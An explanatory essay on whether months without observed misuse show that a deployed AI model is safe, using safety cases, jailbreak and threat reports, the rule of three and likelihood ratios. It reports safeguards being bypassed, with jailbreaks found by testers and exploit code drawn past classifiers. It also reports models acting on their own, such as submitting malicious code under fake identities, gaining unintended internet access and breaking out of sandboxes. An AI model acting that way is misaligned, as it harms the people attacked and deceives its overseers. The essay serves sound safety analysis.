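# Absence of observed misuse as evidence that a deployed AI model is safe

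## What the argument says and why developers need it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and their defenders sometimes cite the absence of observed misuse as evidence that a model already in public use is safe. In its simplest form, the argument is that many people have used the model for months and no one has seen serious misuse, so the model is safe. People reason this way about cars and medicines, often sensibly. The inference is harder to judge for an AI model, because misuse usually happens in private and the worst kinds would be rare even if the model were dangerous.

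Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. It does not include harm from a model's own unintended actions, such as an AI agent breaking into a website nobody asked it to attack. *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes misuse that the company disrupted. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which is using one model's output to train another.

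Catastrophic misuse, such as getting a model's help with a biological weapon, is misuse that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The threshold varies between papers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) refers to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

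A clean record is a stated period of deployment in which nobody observed misuse of a stated kind. The kind has to be specified. Anthropic's models lost any clean record for computer intrusion in 2025, when the company disclosed that attackers had used them in intrusion campaigns, but those disclosures alone don't show whether the models have a clean record for biological weapons.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

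A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case needs an objective, arguments that the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Their example of an objective is that an AI system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Reviewers are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Someone who relies on the absence of observed misuse tends to reverse that presumption and treat the model as safe until a critic can produce an incident.

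The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which developers use tests to show that the model cannot give meaningful help with the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues describe how to make one. A red team, made up of testers who act as attackers, lists the ways users could cause a catastrophe with the model if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either. The developer trains the model further on these tasks to bring out any ability that ordinary testing would miss. If the model still fails, and later modifications are unlikely to change this, the developer can conclude that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

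A sound inability argument is very strong because it holds even for a stolen copy of the model on a server that no one monitors. But it assumes that the red team is roughly as good as users at finding dangerous strategies, which Clymer and colleagues concede is difficult to justify. Users may, for example, connect the model to other software in ways the testers never considered. Deployment looks like a useful supplement to testing, since the public will try far more things than any red team can.

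### Claude Opus 4 and the limits of testing

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently make the inability argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy requires the higher level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Of the two models it released that month, Anthropic could still rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, but not for the more capable Claude Opus 4.

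The tests behind this decision did not show a sharp divide between the two models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with internet access but without Claude scored 25%. Participants who also had Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. Such trials measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

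Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold for this trial at 2.8 times, so Opus 4 fell below it. Every participant in the Opus 4 group also made critical errors. However, Anthropic put an uncertainty of 13 percentage points on the Opus 4 score, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They saw substantially increased risk with Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, and they placed Sonnet 4 clearly below Opus 4.

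Anthropic adopted the stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, writing at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It later wrote that by then it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education who set out to develop such weapons.

Further testing could not easily have removed the doubt. Anthropic gives three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from high test scores: no one knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the outside research group Epoch AI, similarly concludes that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons,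 largely because they reveal only a limited amount. Sceptics can fairly point out that the tests leave out physical obstacles, which weakens the case that the models are dangerous but does not restore the developer's proof that they are incapable of such harm.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that by August 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. He also argued that the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation of models lacked these capabilities.

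The inability argument has since narrowed further and now covers only novel weapons, not known ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

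### Why safeguards make a clean record tempting

Once a developer can no longer show inability, it must rely on safeguards, which are measures that block, detect or deter misuse of a capable model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a typical arrangement in which monitors block responses that look unsafe, human reviewers examine some flagged activity, and the company can suspend offenders' accounts. Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as models became more powerful, developers would move from inability arguments to arguments based on safeguards, which they call control arguments.

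A case built on safeguards is harder to make, because the developer has to show that attackers will not get around the measures, and attackers adapt. The usual evidence before release comes from red teams and from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards). But Clymer and colleagues point out that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than all users combined will after release. If so, deployment is a harder test than any before release, and a developer whose safeguards have been deployed for months with no known disaster will naturally want to count this as evidence that they work.

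Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it reported that since May 2025 it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole field of dangerous questions. The report concerns safeguard failures rather than misuse, but the reasoning is the same. Anthropic cited it to support the conclusion that effective public jailbreaks were rare. Its contractors had also looked for jailbreaks in private online spaces and found none, but Anthropic admitted that it could not tell whether none existed there or the contractors had failed to get into the right places. The bug bounty and outside testers did find jailbreaks, and fixing them took longer than the company had hoped.

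The September 2026 threat report states that, apart from one case of distillation, none of its misuse cases involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. The report presents only a selection of notable and novel cases, so it cannot serve as a count of all the misuse that Anthropic found, let alone all that occurred.

### Two uses of a clean record

A developer can use a clean record as evidence that the model lacks a capability, meaning that people tried to do harm with the model and it did not help them enough to matter. The developer can also use it as evidence that the safeguards work, meaning that the model could have helped these people but the safeguards stopped them.

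The same record will seldom show both that a model lacks a dangerous capability and that its safeguards work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so months without biological misuse would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do, because hardly anyone could use it for biology. If Sonnet 4 could not give much help with a biological weapon, nobody should expect to see such help even without safeguards, so its absence would not show that the safeguards worked. In either case, it is also possible that almost no one tried to misuse the model.

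An episode that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows that a developer can find no clear misuse even when a safeguard has been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

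That is a clean record of a sort, and a better one than most because someone went back and looked. But the classifiers were off, so they can't have been the reason for it. Nor does it show that the models were harmless, since the contractors had been hired for other work and their conversations were mostly short. The discovery made Anthropic less confident. It concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low.

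The distinction matters because a company that takes a clean record as proof that its model can't help with misuse has a reason to relax its safeguards or publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run it). If the safeguards kept the record clean, either change would remove what made the model safe. Anthropic has so far given better reasons for such changes than a clean record. In 2025 it said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold. When it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, it cited retraining and checks on the new classifier.

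### Who makes the argument and who resists it

Developers make the argument, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released the full version of its language model GPT-2. Advocates of open release can apply it to any model whose weights are already public. Sceptics of biological risk draw on a longer record, that of people rather than models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year.

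Safety engineers are among the critics of this argument. Feakins and colleagues object to calling an AI system safe because its developer could not find problems with it, and note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the assumption that a company would notice any problems. His example concerns the models' own actions rather than misuse. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company found out only through a retrospective review.

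The first step in weighing the argument is to state the claim so that some observation could prove it wrong. The next is to calculate how many cases of misuse a dangerous model should have produced in the period, and how surprising it would be to see none. The calculation has to allow for misuse that nobody detects and for cases that come to light only months later. Catastrophic misuse needs separate treatment because attempts are rare. Attackers who hide what they are doing or switch to another model need separate treatment too. The method can then be tested on the intrusions of 2025, whose outcome is now public. The remaining question is how much a clean record should count when a company or regulator has to make a decision.

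## Stating the claim so that it could be wrong

"No misuse so far" is hard to disprove because it leaves so much open. If a critic points to an incident, a defender can reply that it involved an older version of the model, or that it was not serious enough to count. A claim that evidence can test has to settle these points before anyone looks at the record. It should state:

- the model and its version;
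- the safeguards in force;
- the access route, such as a public app, a programming interface (API), a scheme for vetted partners or downloaded weights;
- the kind of harm and how severe it must be;
- the period, with a start date and an end date;
- who looked for misuse, and where;
- what would have counted as a case.

The version and the safeguards matter because developers change both every few months. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. Even if they are, a clean record under the earlier settings is evidence about a different system.

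The end date is easy to get wrong because it is usually earlier than the publication date. The Next Web notes that the risk report Anthropic published on August 14, 2026 covered events only up to July 15.

A claim that a model has not been misused must define what counts as misuse, as two episodes show. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Because this was the model's own action, it would not count against a record of no misuse. In April 2026, users from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. According to a source cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), they had used it regularly since, though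 not for cybersecurity purposes. This episode refutes the claim that no unauthorized person has gained access to the model, but not the claim that no one has used it to attack anybody.

Severity needs a scale fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others because the industry had no agreed standard. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A similar scale for misuse would make it harder to dismiss an incident afterwards as too minor to matter.

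### OpenAI on GPT-2, November 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the model in stages, starting with a version of 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delays gave OpenAI time to study each version before deciding about the next. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million version might affect whether it released the largest one.

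When OpenAI did release that model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. That statement leaves out most of the checklist, but Solaiman and colleagues supply much of what is missing. OpenAI had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements, and had consulted security experts and policymakers. It was looking for code, documentation or actual instances of misuse, and did not count discussion alone. It found some discussion, mainly about spam and phishing, along with a few explicit public plans. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May.

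The full claim is that between February and November 2019, nobody posted code, documentation or examples of malicious use of GPT-2 on the public forums that OpenAI watched. A single working spam tool shared there would have refuted it.

This is a much narrower claim than "no misuse". Solaiman and colleagues divide potential attackers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They considered the last group the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and also the hardest to observe. OpenAI was therefore mostly monitoring places where the less dangerous attackers gather. It also had no usage logs, since anyone could download the released versions and run them privately. It could not rely on recognizing the text they produced either, because its own detector was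 about 95% accurate on the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to use the detector alone.

The record also came from smaller models, and OpenAI used it to help justify releasing a larger one. The 774-million-parameter version had been public only since August. OpenAI had separate evidence that the full model differed little from that version. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version.

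Solaiman and colleagues list the misuse finding as one of several factors in OpenAI's decision to release the model, along with the model's beneficial uses and what OpenAI had learned from its research partners. Holding the model back was also achieving less, since OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August. OpenAI did not claim that the model was harmless. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained it further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. The misuse finding was a reason to think that amateurs were less of an immediate threat than OpenAI had feared, and OpenAI used it in roughly that way.

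### Anthropic on universal jailbreaks, February 2026

Anthropic defined its terms more precisely when it reported that it was aware of no publicly known universal jailbreak against the classifiers it had upgraded in May 2025. "Publicly known" meant that someone could readily find the jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". The company worried most about universal jailbreaks that also left the answers detailed and correct. It reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked briefly would be of little use. The claim covered models under the ASL-3 protections, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

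Anthropic had also predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over the nine months from May to February, that would allow roughly 27 to 54 days. A public jailbreak that kept working for four months would have proved the prediction wrong, and Anthropic saw none. Few developers have said beforehand how much failure they expect, though doing so makes a clean record much more informative.

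There is some reason to trust the search of public spaces, because it is easy to find many published universal jailbreaks for AI models that lack such classifiers. The search of private spaces has no comparable check. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the deep and dark web, parts of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach, including black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic admitted that these firms may have found nothing in private spaces only because they lacked access. Their failure to find jailbreaks for Claude would be more informative if we knew that they had found many for other companies' models in the same places.

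Other items on the checklist weaken the claim further. Anthropic repeatedly changed the classifiers during the period, so the record covers more than one set of safeguards. The company had also planned to run slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, which could have revealed jailbreaks in actual use. It gave this work a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough, so it mainly looked for jailbreaks that people published, sold or reported.

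The largest gap was in the access route. Some users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had exempted them from the classifiers. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a government version of Claude ran without the classifiers on secret networks. Anthropic disclosed both. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did not mention the human feedback contractors because it had not yet noticed that their conversations also lacked the classifiers. In February Anthropic had written that it would treat a failure of its output classifiers as worse than a public universal jailbreak if the model answered harmful queries as a result. The statement about jailbreaks was still true after the discovery, but it had never covered the contractors' access.

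### Anthropic on Fable and Mythos, September 2026

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) describes cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic reported finding no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

By the end of August the public had been able to use Fable 5 for about nine weeks, so this is not a nine-month record. Fable 5 came out on June 9, but Anthropic suspended it on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Access returned on July 1. Mythos had been in use since April, but only by selected organizations. The partner program grew from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A lack of attacks by vetted partners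 is weak evidence of what the public would do with the same model.

The safeguards also changed during those nine weeks. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's classifiers. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic judged this to be routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but by the time Fable returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Nine days before the threat report appeared, Anthropic released new models and safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), so the statement was already about an older system when readers first saw it.

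It is also unclear what would have counted as a case. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If an attacker began on Fable and got all the useful help from Opus, investigators could reasonably record the case under either model. The statement might mean either that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable at all, or only that there was none in the cases it chose to publish. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of the misuse it detects, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases it chose from.

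The claim should also state carefully which kind of harm it covers. It leaves out the one distillation case involving these models, and *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) describes five biological case studies from the same threat report.

Evidence could refute the claim that nobody used Fable 5 in a cyberattack on June 9–12 or between July 1 and August 31, 2026, and that Anthropic's threat intelligence team had looked for such attacks across all its traffic. The victim of a July intrusion might later prove the first part wrong, but only Anthropic can confirm that its team searched all the traffic.

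### Rival explanations of a zero

Even a well-stated record can have several explanations, and only some of them support calling the model safe.

| Why nobody observed misuse | Is the model safe? | Evidence that would favor this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help | Yes, in the strongest sense. It would stay safe without safeguards. | Skilled testers get no useful help with the safeguards off. Attackers with free access try and fail. |
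| Safeguards stopped it | Yes, but only for this version, these safeguards and this access route. | Logs show many blocked attempts, and skilled testers rarely get through. |
| Nobody tried | Unknown. Nothing has tested the model. | Logs show few attempts, and comparable models also attract little misuse. |
| It happened unseen | No. | A fresh search of old conversations finds cases, or investigators miss mock attacks by testers. |
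| Someone knows but has not disclosed it | No. | Later reports add cases to the same period. |
| Attackers used something else | Only compared with the alternatives, and only while those remain easier to use. | The same groups turn up on other models, or arrive when other models become harder to misuse. |

Blocked attempts are especially useful evidence because they show that somebody tried to misuse the model. A developer with no incidents has a much better argument for safety if it has blocked thousands of attacks than if nobody has attempted any. But logs of blocked attempts omit attacks that the classifiers failed to recognize, so they cannot rule out unseen misuse.

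Safeguards cannot explain the lack of GPT-2 misuse, because anyone who downloaded the model could use it however they liked. The Middlebury experiments are evidence that it could have helped people who wanted to misuse it. OpenAI's observations of forums suggest that few amateurs seriously tried, but OpenAI had little idea what states were doing.

Anthropic's jailbreak record is stronger in this respect, because the company paid people to try. More than 100 hackers a month took part in its bug bounty, which offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Some succeeded, so the classifiers could be broken, but the effort needed to find jailbreaks supports the view that the safeguards were working. A criminal could still have found a jailbreak and kept it secret, particularly if it was worth more than the bounty.

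More than one explanation can be true at once. In one case, Fable's safeguards worked and the activity also moved to other models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities through distillation, and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attempts. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they thought were less well guarded.

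The evidence is weaker for most of the hackers in the September report. Some may have avoided Fable because of its safeguards. The price may have put off others, though it matters less to attackers using stolen accounts. At launch, Fable cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Any operation that ended before June 9 could not have used Fable.

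## Calculating what zero incidents can show

How much a record of zero incidents shows depends on how many incidents a dangerous model would have produced over the same period. The record is strong evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have produced dozens, but very little evidence if it would probably have produced none either. Doctors and engineers have long used a few short calculations to tell these situations apart.

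### The rule of three

Suppose that cases of misuse occur independently at a constant average rate of r per year, and that investigators notice every case. If a period of T years is divided into n short intervals, each has a chance of about rT/n of containing a case, so the chance that none does is about (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one case a year, the chance of a year with no cases is e^(−1), or about 37%.

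Statisticians usually test a clean record by finding the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, or roughly 3. Zero cases in T years therefore rule out only rates above about 3/T, at 95% confidence. After one clean year, a rate of up to 3 cases a year is still possible, and after six clean months, up to 6 a year. Even if nobody used Fable 5 for a cyberattack in its nine public weeks up to the end of August 2026, a rate of 17 attacks a year remains possible.

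Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to a medical audience in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell their example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The standard contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. The old agent would have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record is little reason to prefer it.

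Surgeons are also tempted to infer safety from an absence of incidents. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises them to remember the rule of three when they read reports of a zero complication rate, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

The rule also works for people instead of years. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse among roughly 50,000 contractors whose conversations had run without its biological classifiers. If its search caught everything, the rule puts the share of misusers at no more than about 1 in 17,000. Among 100 million users, that share would be up to 6,000 people. The calculation also assumes that contractors hired for other work are as likely to attempt misuse as the public, which is doubtful.

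Some dangerous models will still pass a 95% limit. A model with a true rate of 3 cases a year has a one in 20 chance of a year with no cases. Among 20 such models, on average one would have a clean year by luck, and its developer would be the most likely to mention it. The same problem arises when a developer picks the cleanest of many kinds of harm, or starts counting just after the last incident. The rule holds only for a record chosen before its outcome was known.

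### Comparing a dangerous model with a safe one

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of misuse, but a person deciding whether to trust a model usually wants to compare two possibilities. Let m1 be the number of cases investigators should expect to detect if the model is dangerous, and m0 the number if it is safe. Each is the rate of cases under that possibility, multiplied by the exposure and by the detection share, the fraction of cases that anyone notices. The value of m0 can be above zero because people may still use a safe model for minor harm that counts as a case.

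The chance of a clean record is exp(−m1) if the model is dangerous and exp(−m0) if it is safe. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, exp(m1 − m0), which is how many times more probable a clean record is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous.

| Expected detections if dangerous | Expected detections if safe | Chance of a clean record if dangerous | Chance of a clean record if safe | Likelihood ratio in favor of safety |
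|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 in a billion | 14% | 66 million |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5% | 74% | 15 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.006 | 94% | 99.4% | 1.06 |

The dangerous model is ten times worse than the safe one in every row, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly because the likelihood ratio depends on the difference between the two expected numbers of detections, not their ratio. A clean record is nearly decisive when the expected numbers are 20 and 2. It is nearly worthless when they are 0.06 and 0.006, since both models would almost certainly have clean records.

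The top row needs caution, because even the safe model would have a clean record only 14% of the time. Seeing no cases after expecting at least two is reassuring, but it is also a reason to check whether the monitoring was working. The likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, and a broken detector may explain the record better than either.

The rule of three is a special case of this calculation. If a perfectly safe model would produce no cases, m0 is zero. If a dangerous model would be expected to produce 3, the likelihood ratio is exp(3), or about 20, which is the reciprocal of the 5% in the rule.

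Anyone using the ratio has to define "dangerous" as a number of cases per year, which a model's defenders and critics both tend to avoid. A clean first year should not surprise a critic who thinks the model is dangerous but expects no detectable misuse for several years. But a critic who predicted a wave of easily detected attacks within months ought to change their mind when none occur.

### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

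If observing misuse would raise the probability that a model is dangerous, observing none must lower it, at least slightly. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the probability of a hypothesis before an observation is a weighted average of its probability if the observation occurs and its probability if it does not. People often answer a clean record with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally, the slogan is false in such cases.

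The philosopher Elliott Sober's 2009 paper *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* uses the law of likelihood to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Under this law, an observation favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The slogan conflates whether an absence is evidence at all with how strong that evidence is, and the law separates the two questions. Sober's main example is fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is some evidence that they do not. But few animals leave fossils, so biologists would often expect to find none even if the ancestor existed, and the evidence from not finding one can therefore be very weak.

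Misuse is similar. If the expected number of detections is 20 under one hypothesis and 2 under the other, finding none is very good evidence for the lower rate of misuse. If the expected numbers are 0.06 and 0.006, finding none is only very weak evidence for it. If nobody looked for misuse, both expected numbers are zero, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

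A better objection to relying on a clean record is that m1 is often a guess. Biologists can study how often a given kind of animal fossilizes, but nobody has comparable figures for how often people would misuse a dangerous AI model. Two reasonable people can therefore calculate very different ratios from the same record, though they can at least see that they disagree about m1 and argue about that.

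### What engineers learned from software and driverless cars

Engineers had this argument about software in the early 1990s, when manufacturers were putting more and more of it into critical aircraft systems. Aviation authorities wanted those systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and engineers debated whether running the software for a long time without a failure could show that it was reliable enough.

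Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that failure-free testing cannot in practice show that software is ultra-reliable. They assumed that failures occur at a constant rate, that the testing resembles real use, and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is then t/(t + s), so the odds of a second failure-free period as long as the first are even. To have even odds that software will run for a billion hours without failure, an engineer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

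Applied to misuse, the same formula gives a model with one clean year a 50% chance of another. A model with nine clean weeks has about a 15% chance that the next year will be clean. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption of complete ignorance is unrealistic, so these figures illustrate how little a short record can establish by itself and are not forecasts.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, and assumed that every input had the same chance of causing a failure. Testers would need about 10 billion hours to see a failure, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

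AI developers routinely run many copies of a model. If 100 million people each use it for 100 hours, the total is 10 billion hours. That would be enough exposure if any hour of use were a fair test, as it roughly is for flight software. But ordinary users asking for recipes or help with spreadsheets do not test whether the model would help an attacker. The relevant exposure is the number of serious attempts at misuse, which could be tiny even on a very popular service.

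A record in one setting also does not carry over to another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on who uses it and how, and that engineers had no method for predicting its reliability in one environment from failures in another. For the same reason, Mythos's record among vetted partners does not show how often other users would misuse it.

In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had since made very long simulated tests possible. But engineers running these tests had to trust the program that decided whether each result was correct, so doubts about that program became more important. Developers who use a classifier to scan billions of conversations depend on it in the same way. The limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence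 people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that this limit is fixed.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

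That is the best case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. If the cars did have fatal crashes but were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as equally dangerous and the human death rate as known and fixed. They admit that the human rate changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

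For less serious harm, the required distance is much shorter. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in two months. Similarly, a year without any detected fraud on a popular AI service would be substantial evidence about fraud, because fraud is common. It would be much weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, which would be rare even with a dangerous model.

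In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mentioned neither of the 1993 papers. He also quoted the engineer Phil Koopman, who called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated because researchers have since explored further limits of such calculations. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate to within 20%. Another participant in the discussion accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should be so small. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the measurement would take 14 years, but those cars would be carrying passengers long before anyone knew how safe they were.

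### How prior beliefs change the answer

A likelihood ratio measures how far a clean record should change someone's mind about whether the model is safe, but their conclusion also depends on what they believed before seeing the record. Bayes' rule multiplies their earlier odds that the model is safe by the likelihood ratio to give their new odds.

Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. They expect 3 detections in a year if it is dangerous and 0.3 if it is safe. After a year with no detections, the odds of safety are about 15 to 1, and the probability of danger has fallen from 50% to 6%. The table shows the same calculation for people who start with other beliefs, and for a harm so rare that they expect only 0.06 detections if the model is dangerous and 0.006 if it is safe.

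| Probability of danger before the clean year | Afterwards, if they expected 3 or 0.3 detections | Afterwards, if they expected 0.06 or 0.006 detections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 49% |
| 90% | 38% | 89.5% |

In the middle column, the clean year greatly lowers everyone's estimate of danger, although a person who began 90% sure of danger still has good reason to worry. In the last column, the clean year barely changes anyone's estimate. If they call the model safe after that year, their confidence must come from something else, such as laboratory tests or trust in the developer.

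Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing with software. They asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one example, the engineer had to start with a probability of 45.8%, which the 1,000 hours raised to 50%.

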